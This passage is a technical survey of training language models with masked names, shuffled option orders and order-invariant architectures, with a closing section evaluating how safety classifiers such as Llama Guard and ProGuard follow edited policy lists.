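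Relying on the ordinary meaning of "forecast" is often sensible, but names are short and programmers use them inconsistently. *Hammer* (Lin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a function called `parse_data`, which might read one file format in the training data and another in use. A parameter called `timeout` might take a whole number of seconds in one program and the text "10s" in another.

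### Four ways to supply the meaning

The main studies of arbitrary names differ in how the prompt explains what the names mean. *Description-Driven Task-Oriented Dialog Modeling* (Zhao, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) uses written descriptions to track what a customer asks for in a conversation. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (Wei, Hou and colleagues, 2023) relies on labelled examples. *Meta-Tuning LLMs to Leverage Lexical Knowledge for Generalizable Language Style Understanding* (Guo, Xu and Ritter, 2023) gives the model a few typical words for each class. Hammer, like the prompt above, uses descriptions of functions and their parameters.

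| Task | What replaces the name | What explains it | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue tracking | A number, reassigned for every example | A description | Descriptions, short names and scrambled names beside the number |
| Classification (symbol tuning) | One of about 30,000 numbers, letter strings and words | Labelled examples | Symbol tuning and the same amount of further instruction tuning |
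| Writing style | A number or a random word | Typical words | Random and fixed class names |
| Tool calls | A random string | A description | Different shares of masked examples |

Only the style study directly compares random names with fixed ones while leaving the rest of the prompt alone.

### Numbered descriptions in dialogue tracking

A dialogue tracker records the customer's aims, called intents, and details such as a departure time, called slots. Older trackers wrote abbreviated slot names such as "train-leaveat". D3ST, a model by Zhao and colleagues, is instead given a numbered list of descriptions and writes a description's number followed by the value. If "album the song belongs to" is number 3, the model writes "3: summer anthems".

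D3ST's training randomly reassigns the slot numbers for every example, as name masking does with placeholders. When D3ST is in use, software replaces each predicted number with the slot's name, as *Grounding Description-Driven Dialogue State Trackers with Knowledge-Seeking Turns* (2023) explains. The training of Llama Guard, a safety classifier, also randomly reassigns the numbers of its policy categories.

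Every version of D3ST in the ablation kept the random numbers, so the ablation did not measure their effect. The versions differed in the text beside each number, which was a full description, the original short name, or that name with its letters scrambled. The table gives joint goal accuracy, the percentage of turns in which the model gets every recorded item right, for models with 770 million and 11 billion parameters.

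| Text beside the number | MultiWOZ 2.4, 770M | MultiWOZ 2.4, 11B | SGD, 770M | SGD, 11B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 70.8 | 75.9 | 80.0 | 86.4 |
| Short name | 72.2 | 75.4 | 73.7 | 79.7 |
| Scrambled name | 16.9 | 73.6 | 37.4 | 64.8 |

On MultiWOZ, which uses the same slots in training and testing, the larger model did almost as well with scrambled names as with descriptions, presumably because it had memorised the scrambled names. Scrambling lowered its score by 21.6 points on SGD, where many of the test services are new. The smaller model struggled to learn from scrambled names at all, and Zhao and colleagues stopped its training early.

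The larger model's 64.8 on SGD is still surprisingly high. Its other published scores imply that new services make up about three quarters of the test, so it must have got at least 53 per cent of those turns right without a description or a readable name. The scrambled names kept their original letters, and the prompt still listed permitted values such as "bedroom speaker", which reveal a good deal about what a name meant.

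A model trained with random numbers can still depend on the wording of the descriptions, which was fixed in training. Zhao and colleagues also tested D3ST on five rewritten versions of the SGD descriptions. The larger model's accuracy fell from 86.4 to an average of 77.8, and to 68.9 on the worst version. The version of the model trained with short names fell from 79.7 to 73.0.

### Symbols that only the examples explain

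Suppose a prompt contains several film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", followed by an unlabelled review for the model to classify. The model can answer without using the labelled reviews, because the two words already reveal the task. Symbol tuning removes the instruction and replaces the words with symbols such as "foo" and "bar", so the model has to infer what each symbol means from the examples.

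Wei and colleagues did this with 22 classification datasets, giving 2 to 10 examples per class in each prompt. They started from Flan-PaLM, Google's family of instruction-tuned models, and tested on 11 other datasets, using symbols that did not appear in training. The table shows accuracy before and after symbol tuning. The first two columns of scores come from prompts with an instruction, for which guessing gives 42.4 per cent. For the last column, the researchers swapped the two labels throughout the prompt, so that good reviews were labelled "negative", and guessing gives 50 per cent.

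| Model | Real labels | Arbitrary labels | Exchanged labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 63.9 → 57.6 | 42.4 → 58.2 | 26.5 → 53.0 |
| 62 billion | 74.3 → 75.5 | 57.0 → 71.4 | 23.8 → 57.5 |
| 62 billion, longer pre-training | 77.3 → 78.9 | 56.3 → 71.8 | 27.3 → 62.3 |
| 540 billion | 82.2 → 84.4 | 70.7 → 80.0 | 20.7 → 54.7 |

Extra training alone does not explain the gains with arbitrary labels. Continuing ordinary instruction tuning for the same number of steps raised those scores by at most 2.9 points. Another control labelled each example with a newly drawn symbol instead of using one symbol per class, which left nothing to learn from the examples. Models tuned this way did no better with arbitrary labels than untuned ones, and often did worse.

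Before symbol tuning, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 26.5 per cent with exchanged labels, far below chance, so it was mostly answering with the labels' original meanings. Afterwards it was right about half the time. It had largely stopped following the original meanings, but on average it did not reliably follow the new ones. Results varied by dataset, and on some the tuned models did much better than chance.

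After symbol tuning, the smallest model lost 6.3 points with real labels and scored about the same with them as with arbitrary ones, as though it now treated "positive" as just another symbol. Wei and colleagues suggest that symbol tuning can override a small model's prior knowledge. The larger models gained 1.2 to 2.2 points with real labels, but this could be chance, because the test sets have only 50 to 100 examples each, which gives each average a standard error of nearly two points.

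The choice of symbols made a large difference. After tuning only on numbers, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 33.3 per cent with exchanged labels and 66.9 with real ones, compared with 63.9 on real labels before tuning. After tuning only on words, it scored 54.8 and 60.6. Replacing labels with unrelated real words seems to teach a model to rely less on the usual meanings of label words, which numbers cannot do. The 62-billion-parameter model scored higher on both measures after tuning on words than on numbers. With real labels, the smaller model scored 57.6 after tuning on a mixture of symbols, lower than with any single type, so results probably vary considerably between runs.

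### When the class name itself is the problem

Guo and colleagues trained models to recognise seven kinds of style, such as politeness and formality, and tested them on six others, including humour and sarcasm. Each prompt listed a few words for each class, such as "funny" and "silly" for humorous text. With fixed class names and the simplest prompt, a small T5 model averaged an F1 of 35.58 on the new styles, slightly below the 36.28 from always choosing the most common class. Replacing the class names with random numbers raised the model's average to 50.54.

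Fixed names also made the results depend on the prompt's wording. The researchers repeated the experiment with four templates and four sources of words. The table gives the average F1 over the templates, with the lowest and highest scores in brackets.

| Words supplied for each class | Fixed class names | Random words as class names |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary definition | 36.9 (30.4–42.6) | 54.5 (53.2–55.8) |
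| Published or ChatGPT word list | 40.5 (36.3–43.9) | 53.3 (51.9–54.7) |
| A native speaker's choice | 39.5 (36.1–41.6) | 54.4 (53.9–55.2) |
| Only the original class name | 37.2 (33.7–42.0) | 52.5 (50.2–55.0) |

With dictionary definitions, the standard deviation across templates fell from 5.18 points to 1.08. The worst score with random names, 50.2, was higher than the best with fixed names, 43.9.

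The last row is the most useful for prompt design. The original name stayed in the prompt as the only explanation of the class, but the model had to answer with a random word. In effect, it had to write "lamp" if the text resembled the word "humorous". F1 still rose by 15.3 points, and fuller definitions added only about 2 more. Most of the benefit therefore came from breaking the fixed link between a style and the word the model had to write, and a developer can get that benefit while keeping an informative name in the prompt.

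GoLLIE's masked prompts did not keep the name in this way, although some of its definitions repeated it. The two results are hard to compare directly because Guo and colleagues trained on only seven tasks, which makes the class names easy to memorise.

Guo and colleagues trained T5 for five epochs with random names and three with the other prompts, because the randomised versions took longer to converge.

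### Random strings for functions and parameters

Hammer is a family of small tool-calling models meant to run on devices such as phones. During training, Lin, Wen and colleagues replaced function and parameter names with random strings, including in the correct answer. They also randomised the parameters' default values and moved them into the descriptions, so that a model could not rely on remembering those either.

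One test of dependence on names hid the names in Seal-Tools, a benchmark of automatically generated functions, but left the descriptions complete. The accuracy of xLAM-1B-fc, an existing model trained with ordinary names, dropped sharply, while Hammer's fell much less.

Models trained with masked names still did well with ordinary names. The fairest comparison is between the versions of Hammer and xLAM built on the same model, DeepSeek-Coder. At 7 billion parameters, Hammer averaged an F1 of 74.9 over five benchmarks for choosing the right function and filling in its arguments, and xLAM averaged 67.7. At 1.3 billion parameters, the scores were 70.9 and 66.8. Both were trained on the same 60,000 examples, but Hammer had 7,500 more in which no listed function fitted the request, so the difference cannot be attributed to masking alone.

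The researchers also varied the share of training examples they masked, using a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model trained for one epoch on Seal-Tools. Masking a high share slowed learning on Seal-Tools but improved results on API-Bank, a benchmark the model had not trained on. Training for only one epoch may exaggerate the drawback, because the style models needed longer to learn from random names.

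### Renamed tools in current models

Broadly trained models now handle changes to tool interfaces fairly well. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) evaluated seven models, which succeeded on 97.9 per cent of unaltered tasks and 91.8 per cent of tasks with altered tool interfaces. Faulty tool output lowered success much further, to 45.5 per cent.

Smaller models vary more in how much they rely on tool names. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) renamed 15 tools as "tool_00" to "tool_14" and kept their descriptions. Qwen 3 4B still chose the correct tool every time, while the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B's accuracy fell from 100 to 80 per cent. The untuned Gemma's accuracy also fell, from 73 to 47 per cent, so instruction tuning did not create this reliance on names.

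Narrow fine-tuning can still make a model depend heavily on the exact names of its commands. In *One Task, Many Interfaces*, Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026) tested AgentLM-7B, a model trained on records of successful task completion, in a simulated online shop. The model uses two commands there, "search" and "click". When they renamed these "find" and "press", its average reward fell from 78.9 to 5.5.

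The same model scored 75.7 when software gave the commands neutral names such as "function_01" and translated its calls back. It could therefore act under new names, and counting the commands it wrote would help show what went wrong with the synonyms "find" and "press". After further training with changing neutral names, it scored 81.0 with neutral names and 76.0 with the synonyms. When the researchers swapped the two original names, so that "search" meant click, it scored zero before and after this training.

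### What happens when real names return

A model trained on neutral names may still rely on familiar ones when they reappear. Tajdini and colleagues tested this by adding a more expensive or slower copy of the correct tool, giving the copy the familiar name, and asking for the cheaper or faster option. They compared two 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, one trained with ordinary names and the other with neutral names. Training also penalised the second model for choosing differently when the same tools appeared under other names.

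| Training | Tested with ordinary names | Tested with neutral names |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary names | 29.6 | 59.7 |
| Neutral names and consistency penalty | 28.7 | 60.5 |

With the tools in this order, the names shown at test time mattered far more than the training. The special training did help when the costlier or slower tool came first in the list, raising accuracy with neutral names from 32.4 to 46.9 per cent. The familiar name barely lowered the accuracy of a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, which scored 83.1 per cent before any further training, against 84.2 on the unaltered tasks.

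Hiding the names during use as well as training avoids the relapse, so Tajdini and colleagues keep the translation software in place. On ordinary function-calling tasks, neutral names slightly lowered the accuracy of models that had not trained with them, from 63.7 to 61.5 per cent for Qwen2.5 and from 84.2 to 82.0 per cent for Qwen3.5-4B. After training with neutral names, the two models scored 74.9 and 85.0 per cent respectively, at least as high as the same models trained and tested with ordinary names.

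The loss may be larger in longer tasks. On simulated customer service for a shop, Qwen3.5-4B scored 66.7 after training with ordinary names and 57.3 after training with neutral names and the consistency penalty. For an airline, the scores were 76.0 and 68.0. The margins of error are as large as 11 points for the shop and 14 for the airline, and each score comes from a single trained model. Still, *Live API-Bench* (2025) also found that uninformative function names lowered agents' scores on all of its datasets, slightly on one and severely on two others.

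### How much to mask

Masking names in only part of the training data is a reasonable compromise, but there is little evidence for any particular share. When Wei and colleagues mixed symbol-tuning data with ordinary instruction data, 16 per cent symbol-tuning data was enough to produce most of the improvement with arbitrary labels. Models kept getting better at following swapped labels as that share rose. Mixing in ordinary data did not fully prevent the smallest model from losing accuracy with real labels.

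The variety of tasks matters too. Symbol tuning on only one or two datasets could lower performance with real labels while improving it with arbitrary ones. A developer with few datasets should therefore be more cautious about masking and test with both real and arbitrary names.

Masking also depends on how well the descriptions distinguish the functions. If the description of `get_forecast` were only "returns data for a city", masking the name would remove the only clue that distinguishes it from `get_traffic`. The developer can rewrite the description, leave that function unmasked, or move the old name into the description, as in the style experiment.

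Masking can also lead a model to rely on another cue that happens to predict the answer. In one of Tajdini and colleagues' training runs, each prompt had neutral names and one added near-copy of a tool. The resulting model chose the right tool 70.8 per cent of the time when that tool came before its costlier or slower copy, and 16.5 per cent when it came after.

Random strings are also flawed as training names because a model can easily recognise them. It could learn to read descriptions only when names look like "zk7" and to rely on the name otherwise, which would fit the relapse in the table above. Unrelated real words make this harder, and in symbol tuning they were much better than numbers at weakening old meanings. In Sokoban, training on random action words also carried over to digits and symbols. Words are probably the better choice for a large model that may be given misleading names.

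## Shuffling the order of options and its alternatives

Shuffling options during training makes a model less sensitive to their order, but some sensitivity usually remains. Two alternatives reduce this sensitivity further. *PEARL* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on the orders it handles worst, and *Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) changes the model itself so that order cannot affect the answer.

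### Where order effects come from

A model can come to favour a letter, such as A, or a position, such as first, if the correct answers in its training data were unevenly distributed. The two preferences are hard to separate because the first option is normally also option A. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) concludes that the letters are a main cause of the bias, because removing them notably reduced it, while attaching them to the options in random order hardly changed it. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) calls the evidence from reordered letters inconclusive, because the effect varied widely between models, and reports that the bias persisted when rare symbols replaced the letters.

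Labelling options with letters can offset a preference for the first position. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026), models that wrote multiple-choice questions put the correct answer first more often when the options had no letters. The favoured position also differs between models. On four-option questions in *SCOPE* (2025), ChatGPT and Llama models chose the first option most often, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro favoured the last.

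Order also matters because most language models process text from left to right, so the internal representation of each token can draw context only from earlier tokens. In the list "person, location, organisation", the model processes "organisation" with the other two labels as context but "person" with neither. Reordering the list changes this context, so the model's answer may change even if it has no bias towards any position.

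Shuffling evens out the positions of correct answers, but training covers only a sample of the possible orders. Four options have 4! = 24 orders, and ten have 10! = 3,628,800. If 10,000 sentences share a list of ten labels and the code reshuffles it for each sentence in each of five epochs, training covers at most 50,000 orders, or 1.4 per cent of the total, and the model has to generalise to the rest.

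### Answering with a letter or with the label's text

Suppose a prompt asks what type of entity Oslo is.

| Options in the prompt | Correct answer as a letter | Correct answer as text |
|---|---|---|
| A. person, B. location, C. organisation | B | location |
| A. organisation, B. person, C. location | C | location |

If the model answers with a letter or number, shuffling the options changes the correct output, as name masking does, so the model can't memorise that places are always B. However, the model only has to find the word "location" and copy the letter beside it, which doesn't require a new understanding of the label.

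If the model answers with the label's own text, shuffling the options leaves the correct output unchanged. GoLLIE, which answers this way, did no worse without shuffling. A model that writes "location" from memory, without using the listed options, is unaffected by their order, so a good result on an order test doesn't show that a model uses the labels it is given.

Measured robustness to reordering also depends on how the tester reads off the model's answer. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models' written answers were more robust to reordering than answers inferred from the probabilities of the first letter.

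### What extra shuffling adds

Liu, Go and colleagues (2026) compared shuffling with its main alternatives in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*. A decision model reads a question and a list of options and gives each option a probability in one pass, without writing any text. Other software uses these probabilities to route requests or choose tools. The researchers trained their models from Qwen3-1.7B on 891,107 examples, with the correct options spread evenly over all positions.

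The table gives average results on seven datasets with 4 to 151 options per question. Worst-case accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly in every order tested. If a model answers a question correctly in 23 of 24 orders, it gets almost full credit for that question in average accuracy but none in worst-case accuracy.

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-case accuracy | Passes per question |
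|---|---|---|---|
| One epoch | 67.9 | 57.5 | 1 |
| Two epochs, new orders each time | 68.6 | 58.8 | 1 |
| Four epochs, new orders each time | 67.7 | 58.2 | 1 |
| Four epochs, same orders each time | 67.1 | 53.0 | 1 |
| One epoch, answers averaged over eight random orders | 68.7 | 65.1 | 8 |
| Tree attention, which hides the order of the options | 67.9 | 67.9 | 1 |

Training for extra epochs with new option orders raised worst-case accuracy by only about one point over the one-epoch model. But that model was already trained on balanced positions, so it probably had much of the benefit of shuffling. Among the models trained for four epochs, worst-case accuracy was 58.2 with new orders and 53.0 without them, which supports reshuffling the options in every epoch.

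Training for more epochs just to show the model more orders is less attractive. On the three datasets not in the training data, average accuracy fell from 59.5 after one epoch to 57.1 after four epochs with new orders. Liu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on repeated examples.

They also tried to correct the one-epoch model's answers by estimating its general preference for each position and dividing it out. This widened the gap between average and worst-case accuracy from 10.4 to 12.5 points, so a general preference for certain positions was probably not the main problem. The effect of order seems to depend on the question, which makes it harder to remove.

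### Training on difficult orders

PEARL uses a second, smaller network to look for orders that the language model handles badly. Chen and colleagues applied it to demonstrations, the worked examples in a prompt, and not to label lists. The two networks have opposing goals:

min over θ, max over φ: E[ℓ(θ; Π·p, x, y)] − β E[H(Π)]

Here p is the sequence of demonstrations, x is the new input and y is its correct answer. Π is the order proposed by the second network, called P-Net, and ℓ is the language model's loss. The parameters of the language model are θ and those of P-Net are φ. Training proceeds as follows:

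1. P-Net converts each demonstration into a vector and scores each pair by how much harder the task might become if the two changed places.
2. The Sinkhorn algorithm makes all the scores positive, then repeatedly rescales the rows and columns of the score table until each sums to 1. The result describes a probability distribution over orders.
3. P-Net adds random noise and sharpens the table until it represents something close to a single order.
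4. The language model processes the demonstrations in that order. P-Net's parameters are adjusted to raise the loss, then the language model's parameters are adjusted to lower it.

The entropy term H(Π), weighted by β, penalises tables whose entries stay far from 0 or 1. Without it, P-Net could raise the loss by blending the demonstrations instead of reordering them. The developer discards P-Net after training, so PEARL adds no overhead when the model is in use.

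The researchers trained Llama-3-8B on 13 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, with 150 examples each, and tested it on four others with 100 examples each. The scores measure how closely an output's wording matches the reference answer. Each cell gives the average score over all orders, then the score under the worst order for each example.

| Demonstrations | Ordinary training | Random shuffling | PEARL |
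|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.3 / 49.4 | 57.5 / 48.6 | 62.9 / 56.4 |
| 3 | 57.8 / 38.3 | 56.1 / 39.7 | 63.1 / 46.9 |
| 4 | 59.7 / 30.6 | 57.7 / 31.8 | 63.1 / 39.6 |

PEARL's worst-case scores were 7 to 8 points higher than those for random shuffling, which was hardly better than ordinary training. Average scores rose too, so part of the gain was a general improvement. With four demonstrations, the gap between average and worst case shrank only from 29.1 points to 23.5, so much of the order sensitivity remained.

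Training lasted two epochs, so random shuffling showed the model each example in only about two orders. But more random variety might not have helped. Another baseline averaged the loss over several random selections of demonstrations at each step, and its worst-case scores were similar to or lower than those for shuffling.

The benefit extended to longer prompts. A model trained with PEARL on prompts containing five demonstrations scored 28.2 in the worst case with 64 demonstrations, compared with 20.6 for ordinary training.

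Chen and colleagues suggest that the method could handle other inputs whose order should not matter, and a label list is a natural candidate. If the answers were letters, the code would also have to update the correct letter whenever P-Net changed the order. Demonstrations are much longer than label names and include answers of their own, so the gain may be a different size for label lists.

### Removing order from the model

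Set-LLM changes the two parts of a language model that convey order. Position encoding numbers each token by its place in the prompt, and the attention mask determines which other tokens it can draw on.

Suppose a question occupies positions 0 to 9 and the options are "person", "location" and "geopolitical entity", with one token per word. An ordinary model numbers the option tokens from 10 to 13. Set-LLM starts every option at 10, so "person", "location" and "geopolitical" all have position 10 and "entity" has position 11. Numbering resumes at 14 for the text after the list, whatever the order of the options.

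The new mask lets each part of the prompt attend to text before and after it, but no option can attend to another. Without this restriction, the options "red car" and "blue bus" would look the same to the model as "red bus" and "blue car", because the same words would have the same positions and nothing would show which words belonged together.

Egressy and Stühmer prove that these changes are enough. Let X be a table with one row for each token's representation, A the attention weights and W a matrix of learned weights. An attention layer computes AXW. If reordering the options rearranges the rows by a permutation matrix P, the input becomes PX and the attention weights become PAPᵀ. The layer then computes

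(PAPᵀ)(PX)W = P(AXW)

because PᵀP is the identity matrix. The output is the same as before with its rows rearranged. This holds at every layer, so the text after the list receives the same information in every order and the model gives the same answer. The options cannot carry letters or numbers, which would reintroduce an order, so Set-LLM answers with the text of an option.

The table shows accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions with four options each. In majority voting, an ordinary model answers each question with the options in each of the 24 possible orders, and its most common answer counts as its final answer.

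| Base model | Ordinary, average | Ordinary, worst case | Majority vote | Set-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 56.3 | 26.9 | 60.2 | 65.0 |
| Gemma 7B | 83.5 | 64.3 | 85.6 | 83.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 53.6 | 21.9 | 57.2 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 74.2 | 53.1 | 76.4 | 75.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.0 | 64.5 | 85.3 | 84.1 |

Over these five models and four datasets, Set-LLM beat the ordinary model's average in 18 of 20 comparisons and majority voting in 16. Some of the gain depended on first training the model on about 10,000 general instructions, which gave Set-LLM time to adapt to its new mask and positions. All the models in the table had this training. Without it, Gemma 2B scored 57.8 as Set-LLM and 55.2 as an ordinary model.

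Testing Gemma 2B on ARC-Challenge took 365 seconds with Set-LLM, 358 with the ordinary model and 8,621 with majority voting. All these tests used 32-bit arithmetic, which Set-LLM needs because rounding errors depend on the order of the calculations and can break its guarantee at lower precision. For a developer who normally runs models at 16-bit precision, switching to Set-LLM would therefore add more overhead than these times indicate.

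The May 2025 version of *Set-LLM* does not compare its method with training on shuffled options. The closest substitute is Liu and colleagues' test of tree attention in their decision models. Like Set-LLM, tree attention gives all options the same starting position and prevents them from attending to one another. Its worst-case accuracy was 67.9, at least nine points higher than that of the models trained on new option orders, and its average accuracy equalled that of the one-epoch model.

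Each training step took about 1.2 times as long with tree attention. The median response time rose from 35.5 to 38.7 milliseconds on short requests and from 413 to 598 milliseconds on long texts. Applying tree attention to a finished model without retraining lowered average accuracy by 1.1 points. This fits Brown and McIlroy-Young's warning in *Order Independence With Finetuning* that order-free prompts can worsen the performance of a model that has not trained on them.

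Accuracy suffered more when Liu and colleagues also stopped the options from drawing on the question, falling to 60.5 on average. The model did especially badly on questions with a negation, such as "which is NOT". Options that depend on the rest of the list, such as "miscellaneous", could pose a similar problem for Set-LLM and tree attention, although text after the list can still draw on all the options.

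### Order sensitivity in recent models

Large models now show only a modest preference for particular positions on English multiple-choice questions. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, placed the correct answer to every MMLU question at A, then B, then C, then D. When the models answered directly, accuracy differed between the best and worst positions by 15.3 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 3.6 for GPT-5.2.

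Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the gap to 5.1 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 1.5 points for DeepSeek-V4, but left GPT-5.2's unchanged. Position barely affected DeepSeek-V3.2 in its extended reasoning mode. Position had a larger effect in other languages. In Chinese, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points even with step-by-step reasoning.

This measure can miss many changes in a model's answers, because the gap is zero if the model gets different questions right in each order but the same number overall. Worst-case accuracy does count such changes. On MMLU-Pro, it was between 13.5 and 64.2 per cent lower than average accuracy for the ten existing decision models that Liu and colleagues tested.

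Worst-case accuracy fell further below average accuracy as lists got longer. On a dataset of user requests, the gap for OpenAI's Decisions API was 2.1 points with 4 options and 47.8 points with 151. Part of this increase comes from the method, because the researchers tested as many orders as there were options, which gave the model more chances to fail on longer lists.

The order of options may have little effect on a capable model's answers when lists are short and easy. In tests for *Maya a1* (2026), a 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model changed its answer on at most 2.4 per cent of items with three or five options. Its accuracy was already above 96 per cent, so order could make little difference. A study cited by *Bits or permutations?* could detect position bias only in models with roughly 60 to 95 per cent accuracy.

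### When a guarantee is worth the complexity

Random shuffling is probably enough for a short list when an occasional inconsistent answer does little harm. It needs only a line of code and works with any model. If the only concern is that two users might list the same labels in different orders, software can sort every list alphabetically before it reaches the model. The answers will then be consistent, but a model biased toward the first option can still give the same wrong answer each time.

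A guarantee is more valuable when lists are long, when software acts on the answers without human review, or when a task requires many decisions in a row. Liu and colleagues measured how errors accumulate in web-navigation tasks. One of the most robust models they tested was Mammoth, a 27-billion-parameter decision model. Its worst-case success rate was 88.8 per cent of its average rate after one step, and 53.8 per cent by the fifth.

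Set-LLM and tree attention require access to the model's internals, and models with unconventional attention layers need their own implementation. A developer who can only send prompts to a model can instead average its answers over several orders of the options. Averaging over eight random orders cut the gap between average and worst-case accuracy from 10.4 to 3.5 points, but took about eight times the computation.

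## Safety classifiers that must follow a written policy

A safety classifier checks the messages between a user and a chatbot. The chatbot's operator gives it the conversation and a written policy, usually a list of prohibited categories, and the classifier should judge by that policy alone. If it has memorised its training policy, the operator's edits have no effect. For example, if a crime-fiction service deleted "violence" from the list, the classifier would still block its stories.

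Developers have randomised the category lists of safety classifiers since at least 2023, but few have tested its effect. Recent tests show that many classifiers follow edits to their policies poorly.

### Llama Guard's three changes to the list

In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to answer "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, to list the numbers of the violated categories. Their policy had six categories, but they wanted the classifier to follow any shorter list too, so they randomly changed the lists in the training prompts in three ways.

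In one example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. The table shows each change applied to that reply, with a list of four categories.

| Change | Categories in the prompt | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | O1 Violence and Hate, O2 Sexual Content, O3 Criminal Planning, O4 Self-Harm | unsafe, O3 |
| Drop some categories that the reply does not violate | O1 Violence and Hate, O3 Criminal Planning | unsafe, O3 |
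| Drop every category that it violates | O1 Violence and Hate, O2 Sexual Content, O4 Self-Harm | safe |
| Shuffle the category numbers | O1 Criminal Planning, O2 Self-Harm, O3 Violence and Hate, O4 Sexual Content | unsafe, O1 |

Dropping categories that the reply does not violate leaves the correct answer unchanged, as a dynamic label set does. Shuffling the category numbers changes the number in the answer but not the verdict, so a classifier could still choose between "safe" and "unsafe" from memory. Only dropping the violated category changes the verdict, from "unsafe" to "safe", so it is the most direct way to teach a classifier to comply when an operator deletes a category.

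Deleting rules from the policy teaches the classifier that a missing rule can make a message acceptable, but not that a new rule can make an acceptable message unsafe. The classifier can learn this only from unsafe messages, which make up about half of the data, because a harmless message stays "safe" whichever rules are deleted.

Some of the changed answers may be wrong. The category counts add up to the 13,997 annotated prompts, so each prompt evidently has only one recorded category. If a prompt also violates a second category that the annotators did not record, dropping the recorded one produces a false "safe" answer.

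The guidelines reserve Criminal Planning, which accounts for 58 per cent of the unsafe prompts, for crimes that fit none of the other categories, so it has the same fault as the "miscellaneous" class in entity recognition. If the code drops "Guns and Illegal Weapons" from an example about buying an illegal gun, the request counts as Criminal Planning, but the training answer is "safe".

### How well Llama Guard follows a new list

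Inan and colleagues tested Llama Guard on 1,680 prompts that OpenAI had labelled under a different policy. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all decision thresholds and is 1 for a perfect classifier. Llama Guard scored 0.837 with its own categories in the prompt, 0.847 with OpenAI's categories, and 0.872 when the prompt also included descriptions and two to four examples of each OpenAI category. OpenAI's classifier scored 0.856.

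These figures do not isolate the effect of randomisation, because they all come from one model trained with all three changes. They are also a weak test of whether the model uses the list. The two policies overlap, so a classifier that did not use the list could do well under both. Changing the list raised Llama Guard's score by only 0.010. The paper's appendix compares Llama Guard with other moderation tools and GPT-4, but contains no ablation.

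Another result in the paper is better evidence that Llama Guard uses the list of categories in its prompt. For each category in their own test data, Inan and colleagues listed only that category in the prompt and counted violations of the other five as safe. Llama Guard scored 0.798 for user prompts about guns and illegal weapons. Only 166 of the 6,769 unsafe prompts in the full dataset belong to this category, so a classifier that flagged every kind of harm alike would score around 0.025.

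Llama Guard followed the policy well when all but one category was deleted and the remaining one was familiar from training. Dropping violated categories from the policy during training is probably one reason, but there is no version trained on complete lists for comparison. Llama Guard had more difficulty with unfamiliar categories. On OpenAI's data, it did not distinguish between hate, hate that calls for violence, and violence, which its training policy had combined in one category.

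### When the violated category is missing

In *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) used almost the same method for images. Their classifier, PerspectiveVision, has 11 categories. For each training image, they randomly removed some irrelevant categories from the list and shuffled the rest. They also added copies of unsafe images with only irrelevant categories listed and "safe" as the answer. Annotators had recorded only each image's main category, but Qu and colleagues say they ensured that these images did not violate any of the listed categories.

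They report no ablation of these changes, and their main test did not require the classifier to read the list. PerspectiveVision scored an F1 of 0.844 on held-out images from the same collection, while a set of simpler classifiers, one per category and with no list to read, scored 0.859.

*ProGuard* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier for text and images whose policy has 11 categories divided into 28 subcategories. Each training prompt shows either the broad categories or the subcategories, with shuffled numbers and some entries missing. If the violated category is missing, the model must still answer "unsafe" and make up a short name for the category.

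A classifier trained this way uses the policy's list of categories only to name the category of a violation, not to decide whether the content is unsafe. This suits an operator who wants to be warned about risks missing from the policy, but not one who deleted a category on purpose.

ProGuard was much better at naming categories from its own policy than from other policies. The table gives the percentage of unsafe items that each model categorised correctly.

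| Type of content | Policy | ProGuard-7B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | ProGuard's own | 77.0 | 71.2 |
| Text with images | ProGuard's own | 70.0 | 47.2 |
| Images | ProGuard's own | 76.0 | 30.7 |
| Text | Aegis 2.0 | 49.0 | 63.2 |
| Text | OpenAI | 76.6 | 88.4 |
| Text with images | BeaverTails-V | 58.5 | 63.4 |
| Images | LlavaGuard | 29.9 | 48.5 |

ProGuard beat Gemini on all three tests that used ProGuard's own policy and lost on all four that used other policies. Some of its advantage on the first three probably came from learning how the annotators applied that policy. Training on random subsets of a single policy does not seem to have taught it to apply unfamiliar policies as well as its own.

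Yu and colleagues also removed half the categories at random and tested whether models could detect items that no longer fitted the list. ProGuard-7B's F1 ranged from 57 to 68 over seven test sets, and GPT-4o-mini's from 32 to 57. ProGuard's result is less impressive than it looks, because a model that always answered "not on the list" would score about 67 if half the items fell outside the shortened list. The paper's ablations examine the training method and the balance between text and images, but not the changes to the list.

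GLiGuard, the small classifier with a label dropout rate of 0.15, has separate tasks for judging overall safety and naming the type of harm. During training, Zaratiana and colleagues also shuffled the labels at every step and removed each task with probability 0.05. By default, the final verdict is "unsafe" if either the safety task returns "unsafe" or the harm task detects a harmful category.

An operator who deletes "violence" from GLiGuard's harm categories may see no change, because the safety task, which has only the labels "safe" and "unsafe", can still block a violent message. To enforce only the listed categories, the operator would have to rely on the harm task alone. The paper ablates only the rule for combining the tasks and leaves tests on other policies to future work.

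### Deleting and reordering rules

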